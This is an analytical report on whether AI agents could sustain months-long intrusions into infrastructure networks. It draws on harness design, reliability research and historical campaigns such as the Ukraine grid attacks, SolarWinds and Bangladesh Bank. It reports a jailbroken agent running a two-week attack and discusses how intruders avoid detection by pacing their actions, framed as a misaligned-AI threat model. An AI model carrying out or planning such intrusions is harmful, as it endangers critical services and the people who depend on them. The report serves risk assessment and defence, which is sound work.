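# Reliability of AI Agents over Multi-Week Network Intrusions

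## What is a multi-week intrusion, and what must an AI agent do to sustain one?

An intrusion campaign is a connected series of actions in which an attacker enters a computer network, spreads through it and pursues a goal there, such as stealing documents or switching off equipment. Some campaigns finish within a day. Those that reached power grids, banks and government networks went on for months. Human operators ran them, keeping notes, dividing up the work and returning each morning to a network that had changed slightly overnight. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again. Such an agent might now do some or all of the operators' work, but the ability to break into a computer is separate from the ability to keep going for weeks without losing track of what it is doing.

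The difference matters to anyone who worries about a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Scenarios in which such a system seizes a power grid or a data centre need more than one exploit (the use of a software flaw to get into a machine). The system must also stay in while the owners patch and investigate, and still have an accurate picture of the network weeks later. If agents fail after two days, that is a large obstacle, and the scenarios need a human accomplice or a much better model. Agents have already got in uninvited. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.

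As of December 2026, two OpenAI models have broken into Zero Energy, a hardened simulated company network with no human defenders, in every run they completed, and the faster model took a median of 15.4 hours (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026). Outside the lab, an agent attacked a European telecom provider for more than two weeks under a human who set targets and checked in occasionally (Infosecurity Magazine, *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*). Investigators have not yet published a case of an agent sustaining a campaign for months on its own.

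### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that sorts actions by purpose into fifteen "tactics". Six stages are enough for a reader to follow a campaign: reconnaissance, foothold, gaining privileges, lateral movement, keeping access and reaching the goal.

Northmoor Water is an invented utility with 300 staff. It has an office network for email, billing and payroll, and a second network that runs the pumps. Only a few engineers' computers can reach both. An attacker wants to be able to stop the pumps.

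The attacker starts with reconnaissance, reading job advertisements, the company website and a supplier's press release, and working out which of Northmoor's systems can be reached from the internet. Northmoor's staff notice little or nothing. Then a billing clerk opens a convincing message, which gives the attacker control of her laptop. That laptop is the foothold, the first system inside the network that the attacker controls.

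The clerk's account opens invoices and hardly anything else, so the attacker looks for the credentials of somebody with wider rights, and after a while finds those of an IT technician. These allow lateral movement from the laptop to a file server, and from there to an engineer's workstation. According to MITRE, attackers often have to explore a network to find their target and then pass through several systems and accounts to reach it. Meanwhile, Northmoor may replace the clerk's laptop any week, so the attacker also sets up a second way in and checks now and then that it still works. The engineer's workstation leads to the pump network. Even there, the attacker has to learn which pumps matter and how the operators would respond before stopping the pumps would cause more than a minor disruption.

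In practice, an attacker often returns to earlier stages rather than completing them all once in order. Each new machine requires a little reconnaissance, and a changed password can send the attacker back two stages. The attacker must also maintain access and avoid detection throughout the intrusion.

The attacker has to carry state from one loop to the next, meaning what it has done, what it controls, what failed and what it is trying to achieve. By the third week at Northmoor, it should know that the file server restarts on Sundays, that the technician's password stopped working on the 9th, that one payroll machine set off an alarm and is best left alone, and that the pumps are the target. A human team keeps some of this in shared notes and remembers the rest. An agent also has to store it somewhere, and its options depend on its design.

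### The parts of an agent

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula that many engineers use: agent = model + harness. The model is the trained language model, which receives text and produces text. It retains nothing between calls, so any earlier information it uses must be included in the current call. The harness is all the software around the model. As *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it, the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where to store state, how to recover from failures and when to stop.

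In one turn of the loop at Northmoor, the harness would send the model the goal and the history so far. The model would return a request, such as one to list the folders on the file server. The harness would run the request and add the result to the history, then start the next turn by sending the model the goal and the longer history.

The history can't grow forever, because a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. This limit is the context window, which engineers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). As a hypothetical but plausible example, suppose the window holds a million tokens and the agent takes one action a minute, each returning 2,000 tokens. The window would fill in a little over eight hours, and three weeks of round-the-clock work would fill it about sixty times.

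Performance also declines before the context window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that a model recalls information less accurately as the number of tokens rises. This is partly because the model's underlying design relates every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, and its attention has to cover all of them. Anthropic describes the decline as gradual, with no sudden drop at any particular length.

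The usual remedy is compaction: when the context window is nearly full, the harness has the model summarise the history and continue from the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs in the summary, drops redundant tool output, and continues with the summary plus the five files it opened most recently. Compaction can lose details that matter later. At Northmoor, the plan on day 19 depends on the file server restarting on Sundays, but on day 3 that fact looks unimportant, and a sensible summary leaves it out.

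A harness can keep more than the summary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that decisions about what to retain are irreversible unless the original is stored outside the context window. It describes a design in which the harness keeps an append-only log of every event in the session. The model can reread any part of the log, and if the harness crashes, a new one can resume from the last event. This solves storage, but the agent still has to realise that the log contains something worth looking up.

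Agents can also write notes to files and read them back later. In Anthropic's best example, Claude played Pokémon, keeping tallies over thousands of steps and mapping the places it had explored. After each context reset, it read its notes and continued playing for hours. This demonstrates continuity, but without an adversary changing the map or hunting the player while Claude read its notes.

Two further methods spread the work over several context windows. The harness can clear the window and start a fresh agent with a written handover, or a lead agent can give helper agents narrow tasks. A helper might use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. How much of this support an agent needs changes quickly from model to model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit. Compaction alone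 did not fix this, and fresh starts became essential. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not do this, and the engineers removed the fresh starts. So a report that "agents" fail on long tasks describes one model in one harness, and may be out of date within months.

### Capability, reliability and coherence

An agent is capable of a step if it can do it at all, and reliable if it does it nearly every time. Testers sometimes measure these separately, as the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds and the chance that all of them do. If an agent gets a step right 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a better than 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only about a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. The first score alone therefore makes the agent look more reliable than it is.

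In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability separately from capability. They borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency (whether the agent behaves the same way on repeated runs), robustness (whether it copes with faults and reworded instructions), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how bad its failures are). They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer service tasks and on general research tasks involving web browsing and files, repeating each task five times.

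Their score for consistency of outcomes is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on a task. It equals 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. The agent with the 80% step scores 0.36.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a lot and overall reliability only a little. The models tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a problem. This is decent evidence that models can become much more capable without becoming much more reliable. It is weak evidence about intrusions, because the tasks are short, Rabanser and colleagues used a single harness for each set, and the newest models in the sample, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the ones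 that broke into Zero Energy.

The reliability an intruder needs also varies within a campaign. During reconnaissance, capability is nearly enough, because a failed lookup wastes only a minute and the agent can try again. On the engineer's workstation at Northmoor, a failed attempt may prompt someone to report it.

Coherence is whether the agent keeps to one plan and one true picture of the situation over the whole campaign. None of the twelve metrics that Rabanser and colleagues propose covers it, because their consistency scores compare separate runs, while coherence concerns whether the later parts of a single long run fit the earlier ones. The agent at Northmoor could be capable and execute every command correctly, yet make no progress because it lacks coherence. On day 12 it might try the technician's password again, having lost the note that it stopped working on day 9. On day 15 it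 might spend six hours copying payroll records, which are easy to reach but have nothing to do with pumps.

People can keep an AI-assisted intrusion coherent. TechCentral.ie's *Russian hackers used Claude AI to automate cyberattacks on Europe and Ukraine* reports Anthropic's finding that the Russian group Midnight Blizzard attacked more than 20 organisations between December 2025 and August 2026 and used Claude in virtually every phase. The campaign lasted about eight months, but it is weak evidence that a model can sustain one on its own, because the hackers were there to remember what the operation was for.

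### Three clocks

"Eight months" describes an intrusion's elapsed time, which is one of at least three relevant measures. Elapsed time is the calendar time from the start of an intrusion to its end. Active operator time is the number of hours when a person or agent is working on the intrusion. The task horizon describes the AI model rather than the intrusion. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

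METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, popularized the task horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a four-hour horizon means METR expects the model to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert four hours. People often misread it as the time an agent can work alone, but the agent usually finishes these tasks several times faster than the expert. The estimates are also rough. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A 50% success rate is also low for an intruder who gets only one chance. The UK's AI Security Institute, which built Zero Energy, also calculates horizons for hacking tasks at 80% success, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

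Suppose the attack on Northmoor begins on 1 March and ends on 31 August. The attacker spends 14 hours on reconnaissance and on the message to the billing clerk, then waits three weeks for her to open it. In April, the attacker spends 20 hours working through the office network to the file server, then gets stuck because the engineer whose workstation they need is on leave until June. Getting onto that workstation takes another 10 hours. Learning the pump network takes 16, and then the attacker waits for the right date. Active operator time totals 60 hours, a little over one per cent of the six months of elapsed time.

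*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on horizons, counts a month as 167 working hours, so a six-month task would take about 1,000 hours of skilled labour. The Northmoor campaign contains 60 hours, a difference of about four doublings of the task horizon. This matters because, according to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, METR hopes that the trend in horizons can give advance warning of AI that could cause catastrophic harm. Anyone who used the campaign's six calendar months as its task length and waited for a six-month horizon would expect that warning far too late.

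The 60 hours are only part of the difficulty. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas the Northmoor campaign has four stretches of work separated by long gaps, and each stretch relies on what the attacker learned in the earlier ones. Waiting is easy for software, but an agent that resumes in June with notes from April has to check which of them are still true. It also can't shorten the wait for the engineer to return from leave by working faster.

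Elapsed time can also understate the labour in a campaign. If ten operators had worked on Northmoor full time for the same six months, the campaign would have taken about 10,000 hours of labour, more than 160 times the actual amount.

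## Why did attacks on infrastructure take months, and how much of that time was active work?

Northmoor's 60 hours are a made-up figure. Investigators of real campaigns mostly recover dates, such as the first suspicious login, the theft of the passwords and the day of the attack. The gaps between those dates last weeks or months, and an intruder may have spent them reading network diagrams for eight hours a day or ignoring the victim altogether. If the gaps were empty, an AI agent would have to do perhaps two weeks of skilled work and resume it a few times, but if they were full, it would have to do nearly two years of skilled work.

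### Three campaigns by date

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers struck three Ukrainian electricity distributors within 30 minutes and cut off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. The campaign had begun about nine months earlier, in March 2015, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the body through which North American power companies share threat information.

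The attackers got in through emails with malicious Office documents, more than six months before the outage. They collected passwords, took over the system that controls who may log in, and found a way from the office networks into the networks that run the grid. Each of the three companies managed its grid with a different program, and the attackers learned to operate all three. They also wrote firmware (the software built into a device) that wrecked the boxes carrying commands to the substations. SANS and E-ISAC have high confidence that the attackers tested their tools first, probably on their own equipment. The attackers caused the outage by hand, opening the breakers through the control software that the companies' operators used. Malware helped them get in and slowed the repairs.

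SANS and E-ISAC rate long reconnaissance as the attackers' strongest skill, above any of their tools. But both organizations worked from public information, and they infer the reconnaissance largely from how well the attack went, since switching off three separate grids in half an hour could not have been luck. The attack's success is good evidence that the attackers learned a great deal, but much weaker evidence that the learning took nine months.

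The SolarWinds compromise lasted longer. Russian attackers hid a back door, SUNBURST, in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that organisations use to manage their networks. According to a chronology by SolarWinds, the October 2019 release contained changes that apparently tested whether the attackers could insert code. The attackers put the back door itself into releases from 20 February 2020 and removed it from the company's systems in June. According to a review by Harvard's Belfer Center, SolarWinds sent the corrupted updates to its 18,000 Orion customers between March and June. It learned of SUNBURST on 12 December 2020, when the security company FireEye warned it. TechTarget's *The SolarWinds attacks* gives SolarWinds' later estimate that the attack affected fewer than 100 customers.

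TechTarget at first dated the SolarWinds breach to 4 September 2019, with test insertions through November. SolarWinds then told the Senate Intelligence Committee that its forensic firms had found unauthorised access as early as January 2019, and that they could not establish which of three likely routes the attackers had used. The earlier date added eight months to the campaign, which makes about 23 months up to FireEye's warning. Duo, a security company with its own news site, reports that SolarWinds' chief executive called the January activity "very early reconnaissance" and said it explained what the attackers could do that autumn. He may be right, but the dates would be the same if an intruder had looked around in January, lost interest and come back in September.

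In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI reported signs that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had kept footholds in some victims' networks for at least five years. The agencies believe the group wants to be able to disrupt services such as power and water in a major crisis or conflict.

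Once the group has working accounts, it does very little except look around and renew those accounts. In one network it probably copied the central password database from three servers over four years, and in another it copied the database twice in nine months. At a water utility it moved to four servers over nine months. One of them was next to the control equipment and may have given the group a way to reach treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

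Officials and researchers disagree about whether Volt Typhoon has kept its access to critical infrastructure. According to The Record's *NSA*, officials later described the group as "not successful" at persisting there. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reports that Dragos, an industrial security company, found the group attacking American utilities through 2025 and warned that some of the breaches may never come to light. Both have a stake in the question, since the NSA was describing its own results and Dragos sells protection. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) reports that on 23 April 2026 CISA and its foreign partners still listed Volt Typhoon among the groups that spy and steal data through hijacked home and office devices. So the group is active, but it is unclear how many of its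 old footholds survive.

### Where the months went

The dates allow a rough sorting of each campaign into five kinds of time.

| Kind of time | Ukraine, March to December 2015 | SolarWinds, January 2019 to December 2020 | Volt Typhoon, five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a victim or an opportunity | Staff opening the emails | Orion's release dates, then customers installing the updates | A crisis with the United States |
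| Building tools | Substation firmware and its testing | Test code in October 2019, SUNBURST in February 2020 | Little, since the group rarely uses malware once inside |
| Studying the target | Three different grid programs | Possibly January to September 2019 | Research before entry, then diagrams of control equipment |
| Staying quiet | Unknown | Removal of SUNBURST in June 2020, six months before its discovery | Most of the period |
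| Hands-on activity | Password theft and spreading, then the afternoon of the attack | Inserting the code, then work inside chosen customers | Four servers in nine months, and repeated password theft |

These kinds of time overlap. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the SolarWinds attackers acquired most of their internet infrastructure between December 2019 and March 2020, so they were working elsewhere during the apparent pause between the test code and the real back door. The same is true of the Ukrainian firmware, because attackers usually develop firmware on their own systems, which the victim's investigators can't examine. From inside the victim's network, a month spent reading stolen diagrams looks the same as a month of inactivity.

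Whether a machine could go faster depends largely on who causes the delay. Some delays come from the attackers, who may be short of people, need time to write firmware or not yet understand the control software. Others come from the victim, when the attackers must wait for a software release or a login. SUNBURST could reach customers only after SolarWinds released a version of Orion and the customers installed it, however quickly the attackers worked. Volt Typhoon's pace depends on relations between Beijing and Washington, so its five years reflect the absence of a crisis and are almost no guide to how hard the work was.

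### Exercises with known dates

Red teams, which attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences, know what they did and when. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a three-month exercise against an American infrastructure organisation. CISA's team first sent tailored emails to 13 employees. One employee ran the malicious files, but a security control unknown to the team stopped the files from working. The team then got in through a web shell (a hidden page that lets an outsider run commands on a server) left behind by an earlier security test.

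After that, the team moved quickly. It reached several servers within a week. About two weeks after getting in, it controlled a server that manages logins for the Windows network, which gave it access to nearly every Windows machine in the organisation. Progress was much slower for the rest of the three months. Over several weeks, defenders cut the team's access down to four machines, and the team had to spend time rebuilding it, work that the table above doesn't cover. The team also held a set of administrators' workstations for several weeks and checked now and then whether anybody had carried one into a more sensitive network. As far as the team could tell, nobody did, and it eventually lost access to the workstations. It never found a path to the industrial control equipment.

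These weeks are an imperfect guide to real campaigns. CISA had told the defenders about the vulnerability its team had used, so they knew where to look, which made the team's work harder than a real intruder's. Later the organisation and the team agreed that the defenders would watch without interfering so that the exercise could continue, which made the work easier.

CISA (2024) describes a longer exercise, against a large federal agency in 2023. It took about eight months, including three of joint work with the defenders. The agency noticed nothing during the other five, as ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* also reports. The team took full control of one part of the network but could not get from there into the Windows part because it had no passwords for it. It got into the Windows part separately, through a phishing email, and gained full control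 there only after a senior administrator logged in to a server the team already held. Even an agent working ten times faster would have had to wait for that login.

### What dwell time and breakout time measure

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for incidents that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days, and intruders who used one back door, BRICKSTORM, stayed for nearly 400 days. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the overall median largely to the number of intruders who stayed hidden for a long time, often in network equipment that security software does not monitor. The 14-day median combines short criminal intrusions with long espionage ones, so it doesn't represent either very well.

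Dwell time also depends as much on the defenders as on the intruder. A spy who finished the work in a week but stayed unnoticed for a year has a dwell time of a year. So 122 days is an estimate of how long spies can stay. They needed at most that long to do the work, and usually much less.

Another measure, breakout time, is the interval between an intruder's first access and lateral movement to a second system. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal groups in 2025 at 29 minutes, 65 per cent faster than in 2024, with a fastest case of 27 seconds. Volt Typhoon took nine months to reach four servers at the water utility. Criminals want money soon and lose little if the victim notices an hour later, whereas Volt Typhoon's operation fails if the victim notices at all. The difference in speed therefore doesn't show that criminals are better hackers.

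The criminals' figures do show that some waiting comes only from a lack of coordination between groups. Often one group breaks in and hands the access to another. Kutscher reports that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the second can start at once. Kutscher does not mention AI playing any part in this change.

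### An estimate of active hours

Operator hours can't be calculated from dates alone. This estimate multiplies operators by sessions per operator by hours per session for each part of a six-month campaign, then adds up the parts. All the values below are assumptions.

Both cases cover 26 weeks. They allow four weeks for getting in and spreading, more than the two that CISA's team needed after its entry. The attackers spend the next 20 weeks studying the target and keeping access, and the last two preparing and carrying out the attack. The low case resembles Volt Typhoon, with one target, no custom tools and one person checking in once a week during the middle 20 weeks. The high case is closer to Ukraine, with a team of four studying the target throughout, three developers spending ten working weeks on tools, and eight people at the end to take down several sites together.

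| Part of the campaign | Low case (operators × sessions each × hours) | High case (operators × sessions each × hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, getting in and spreading | 1 × 12 × 3 = 36 | 4 × 20 × 6 = 480 |
| Weeks 5–24, studying and keeping access | 1 × 20 × 1 = 20 | 4 × 60 × 5 = 1,200 |
| Weeks 25–26, preparing and attacking | 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 | 8 × 10 × 8 = 640 |
| Building tools, outside the target network | 0 | 3 × 50 × 8 = 1,200 |
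| Total | 80 hours | 3,520 hours |

Neither total includes managers' time, failed attempts on other victims, or rebuilding after defenders cut off access. At METR's 167 working hours to the month, the low case is about half a month of one person's work and the high case about 21 months. The high case is 44 times the low one, or between five and six doublings of a task horizon, which makes it hard to predict when agents will be able to do this work.

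Much of the uncertainty comes from the middle 20 weeks. The low case assumes only a weekly check during that period, while the high case assumes that four people each spend about 15 hours a week studying the target. Using the high case's assumption for those weeks raises the low total from 80 hours to 1,260. The dates are not enough to determine whether the attackers were actively working during that time.

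In both cases, nobody is connected to the target for much of the six months. In the low case, somebody is connected for less than 2 per cent of the 4,368 hours. In the high case, the operators spend a combined 2,320 hours inside the network. Somebody would be connected 53 per cent of the time if they never overlapped, and about 11 per cent if they always worked side by side. So even a large, hard-working human team is absent from the network for nearly half of the six months, and probably for far more.

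### Could a machine skip the quiet months?

One interpretation is that most of those months were idle time, since human teams sleep and have other targets. The hand-off figures show how quickly a delay can disappear once someone works to remove it, and CISA's team went from first entry to control of a Windows network in two weeks. An agent doesn't need time off, and its operator can run many copies of it. Copies could write the firmware and study all three grid programs at the same time, which might shorten a campaign like the Ukrainian one from nine months to a few weeks.

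Another reading is that the months served a purpose. The attackers in Ukraine had one afternoon to operate three unfamiliar control systems correctly. Volt Typhoon steals passwords again when its old copies go out of date, and CISA reports that the group continues to devote resources to understanding its targets. Haste can also expose an intruder. In the three-month exercise, CISA reports, defenders found the team on one important server because it had used a stolen key to log in to several machines at times and for durations that did not fit the key's normal use. An agent that compresses a six-month intrusion into ten days gives defenders much more to notice each day.

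Whether an intruder gains by hurrying depends on how much speed raises the risk of each action. Suppose an intrusion takes 500 actions, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of giving the intruder away, and each day inside adds a 0.5 per cent chance of accidental discovery, for example through a routine audit. The chance of staying hidden is 0.999^500 × 0.995^180, or about 25 per cent, over 180 days, and 0.999^500 × 0.995^10, or about 58 per cent, over ten days. But the ten-day intruder performs 50 actions a day, while the slow one performs about three. If working at that pace triples the risk of each action to 0.3 per cent, the ten-day intruder's chance falls to about 21 per cent, slightly below the slow intruder's. With these invented numbers, the two do equally well when the faster pace makes each action about 2.7 times as risky. Judging whether machines can skip the quiet months would require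 knowing that multiplier for real networks.

The reasons these attacks took months, and the share of that time spent on active work, probably vary a great deal. The federal agency noticed nothing for five months, so a hurried intruder might have done just as well there. Ukraine's distributors apparently had nobody continually watching their control networks, so the need to learn three systems explains the attackers' nine months there better than fear of discovery does. Volt Typhoon already had the access it wanted and only had to maintain it and wait, which would take an agent little effort as long as it noticed when its passwords and notes were out of date. SolarWinds is the hardest case to judge, because nobody has explained what the attackers did between January and September 2019.

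Logs of the operators' sessions would be the most helpful evidence of how much of the time was active work, because they would show whether somebody spent the quiet weeks searching through files or only checking that a connection still worked. These logs are scarce partly because many organisations delete them after 90 days, as Kutscher points out. If such an organisation discovers an intruder on day 400, the logs from the first 310 days are gone. Even complete logs would not cover the reading and tool-building that attackers do on their own machines. Investigators could see that work if they seized the machines or, where the attacker used an AI agent, obtained its transcripts from the company that runs the model.

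Another test is when the attackers learned the facts they used in the final attack. If they knew all of them by the second month, they spent the other months idle or waiting for a particular date. If they were still correcting their picture of the network in the last two weeks, they were still using the time to prepare. The first cases run by agents show no consistent pattern so far. In one that Kaspersky reported, two quiet weeks were followed by hours of agent activity. In another, reported by Unit 42, the breach took ten hours.

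The cleanest evidence would come from an experiment that red teams could run now. Several teams of equal skill, some human and some using agents, would attack copies of the same defended network with the same goal. Half would get two weeks and half would get six months. If the fast teams got as far and the defenders caught them no more often, the view that most of the months were idle time would be right for networks of that kind. If the fast teams reached the control equipment but didn't know what to do with it, or the defenders threw them out in the first week, agents would need months much as people do.

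## How often do human hacking teams make mistakes?

Comparing agents with human teams requires some idea of how well human teams do, and they may do worse than their reputation suggests. Two of the best-documented campaigns, against Ukraine's power grid and Bangladesh's central bank, ended in 2016. Both teams prepared for months and got deep into their targets, but they bungled the last step and failed to get most of what they seem to have wanted.

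### Ukraine's grid, 2016

Around midnight on 17 December 2016, a program that security companies call Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE opened every circuit breaker in a transmission station north of Kyiv and blacked out a large part of the city. The attackers of 2015 had opened breakers by hand. Operators restored power in about an hour after the automated attack, whereas the 2015 outages had lasted up to six, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*. It was hard to see why anyone would build such a tool for an hour's blackout, and *CRASHOVERRIDE*, the security company Dragos' first account of the malware in 2017, raised the possibility that the attack was only a proof of concept.

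Joe Slowik, a researcher at Dragos, later studied logs from the victim's network and reached a different view, which Greenberg (2019) describes in *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*. In his view, the blackout was only the first step. The attackers next disabled the station's computers so that the staff could no longer see what the equipment was doing. Then they tried to switch off four protective relays, devices that open a breaker when the current becomes dangerous. The staff would hurry to restore power by hand, unaware that the protection was gone, and the overload could wreck a transformer, which might have taken weeks or months to repair.

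The relay tool failed because of an elementary programming mistake. *Anatomy of an attack* (Slowik, 2018), which calls the tool "effectively useless", reports that it reversed the order of the numbers in each network address, so its traffic never reached the relays. The programmers had also fixed the list of targets inside the tool, so an operator who spotted the fault during the attack could not have worked around it.

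The plan probably also had a timing fault. Slowik found that the malware waited two hours after the blackout before disabling the computers, although Greenberg says one hour. The operators restored power after about an hour, so the sabotage might have come too late even with the right addresses. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers targeted hundreds of control systems but compromised fewer than they intended.

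Haste may explain some of this. Dragos links the 2016 team to the 2015 attackers, and SANS and E-ISAC believe those attackers tested their tools beforehand. The 2016 team was in the office network by October at the latest but didn't reach the control network until the start of December. Slowik's logs show them still exploring it on 12 December, five days before the blackout.

They made other mistakes without being stopped. On 12 December they tried one administrator password on more than 100 machines in quick succession. They also stole passwords with a well-known public tool that they had barely disguised. Slowik finds this choice curious for such a capable team, since ordinary antivirus software could have caught the tool. Either mistake might have ended the campaign in a closely watched network, so how many mistakes a team can make without being stopped depends on the defenders as much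 as on the attackers.

All of this depends on an inference about what the attackers wanted. Dragos concludes that the attack on the relays failed, but if the attackers only wanted to demonstrate a blackout, they succeeded, and the failure of the relay tool mattered little. It is similarly unclear whether the Triton malware failed when it shut down a Saudi refinery in 2017, since it could have caused an explosion. Slowik's reading, that the attackers wanted more than a blackout, fits the evidence better, because otherwise they had little reason to go after the relays an hour or two later. The size of the failure is less certain, because, as Slowik points out, other safeguards in the station might have prevented any physical damage.

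Suspected Russian military attackers have attempted simpler attacks since the 2015 and 2016 blackouts in Ukraine. Each blackout combined several kinds of sabotage, many of which were missing from the attacks with a successor tool, INDUSTROYER.V2, according to Google Cloud. A simpler attack has fewer parts that can fail, though Google Cloud presents the change mainly as a way to make the tools easier to deploy. A simpler attack also does not guarantee a result. A decade after the Ukrainian blackouts, an attack on Poland's grid ruined some devices but caused no outage. Dragos considers that attack rushed and opportunistic, according to SecurityWeek.

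### Bangladesh Bank

The theft from Bangladesh Bank took longer to prepare. In an affidavit published by the US Department of Justice, the FBI ties the hackers to North Korea and dates their first research on Bangladeshi banks to October 2014, sixteen months before the money moved. In January and February 2015 the hackers emailed the central bank's staff as a fictitious job applicant, and at least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file linked in the emails. By March the hackers had a back door in the network. In May somebody opened accounts in the Philippines under invented names to receive the money. In late January 2016 the hackers moved to the computer that connected the bank to SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment orders.

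The hackers made small mistakes throughout the operation. In August 2015 they spelled the fake applicant's name "Aflam" in an email address and "Ahlam" in the message, which the FBI believes was accidental. On 27 January 2016 a program on a bank computer crashed, probably because of something a hacker did while removing traces. The crash preserved a copy of the computer's memory, which contained two of the hackers' internet domains and helped the FBI connect this break-in to another.

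That other victim was a currency exchange in South America. One of the hackers' attempts to log in to Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT computer used the exchange's name, although the bank had no such account. The hackers got in anyway. The FBI thinks they made the mistake because they were running several intrusions at the same time. This experienced human team apparently confused one victim's credentials with another's, which is the kind of error people worry an agent will make when it loses track of its state.

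On 4 February 2016 the hackers ordered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held Bangladesh's dollars, to make 35 payments worth $951 million. Das and Spicer of Reuters found that the New York Fed rejected all 35 orders because they lacked the names of the correspondent banks that would pass the money on. The hackers filled in the missing details and resent the orders the same day, and five went through automatically. Fortune (2016) puts the value of the other 30 at $850 million.

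| Orders | Value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to the Philippines | $81 million | The New York Fed paid, and most of the money disappeared |
| 1 to Sri Lanka | $20 million | The New York Fed paid, but a misspelling led to a reversal |
| 30 others | $850 million | The New York Fed held the orders and never paid |

In the popular version, a typo stopped the billion-dollar theft. Reuters helped start that version with an article that Fortune ran as *How a Typo Helped Stop a $1 Billion Bank Heist* (2016). According to OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, the thieves wrote "fandation" for "foundation", Deutsche Bank asked Bangladesh Bank about it, and the query blocked a further $850 million to $870 million.

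Better evidence supports the misspelling, but not the claim that it stopped the other orders. Fortune (2016) reported in June that the New York Fed said it had blocked the 30 orders for a sanctions review and only afterwards judged them potentially fraudulent. In July, Das and Spicer found a reason for the review. The Philippine bank's address contained the word Jupiter, which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran. The misspelling led to the reversal of only the $20 million payment. The FBI gives the same sum but credits the receiving bank in Sri Lanka with stopping the payment.

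The hackers ended up with $870 million less than they ordered. The misspelling caused about 2 per cent of that shortfall, and the missing bank names caused none of it directly, because the hackers corrected them within hours. It is debatable whether the remaining 98 per cent was the hackers' mistake. They chose the receiving bank, but few people would expect its address to match the name of a sanctioned tanker, and a person familiar with the Fed's handling of the case called the match a "total fluke".

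Jupiter is also an incomplete explanation, because the word appeared in the four Philippine orders that went through. On Thursday evening, Fed staff queried 12 orders partly because they paid individuals, which none of Bangladesh Bank's 285 payment orders in the previous eight months had done. The five successful orders cleared automatically before anybody looked at them.

The defenders' mistakes helped the hackers at least as much. The bank's computer system had no firewall. The hackers had disabled the printer that produced SWIFT confirmations, and the official on duty on Friday took this for an ordinary printer fault and went home. Bank staff first saw the Fed's questions on Saturday and replied to an email address that Fed staff read only on weekdays. The Fed didn't tell them until Tuesday, Dhaka time, that it had alerted the correspondent banks. A Bangladeshi government panel also suspected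 that an insider had helped the hackers, which would make the parts that went well weaker evidence of the hackers' skill. By January 2026, Bangladesh had recovered about $14 million on top of the Sri Lankan payment, according to Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist*.

### What leaked chats reveal

The fullest leak from inside a hacking group came from Conti, a ransomware gang that locked up or stole victims' data and demanded payment. Someone published its chats in early 2022, after the gang declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Wired's *The Workaday Life of the World’s Most Dangerous Ransomware Gang* describes two years of fragmentary conversations, which its reporters read in machine translation.

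Conti had departments with their own budgets and a boss, "Stern", who constantly pestered the staff for reports, according to Krebs on Security (2022). The gang had between 65 and just over 100 employees and spent several thousand dollars a month on security tools, partly to see how many of the tools recognised its malware. In August 2021 a manager told a subordinate to check quietly on the network administrators once a week (Krebs on Security, 2022). Conti also required security software on every administrator's computer and used it to watch the staff, according to it-sa 365 (2022). The gang supervised its staff closely, but some of this supervision seems to have been aimed at untrustworthy employees rather than technical mistakes.

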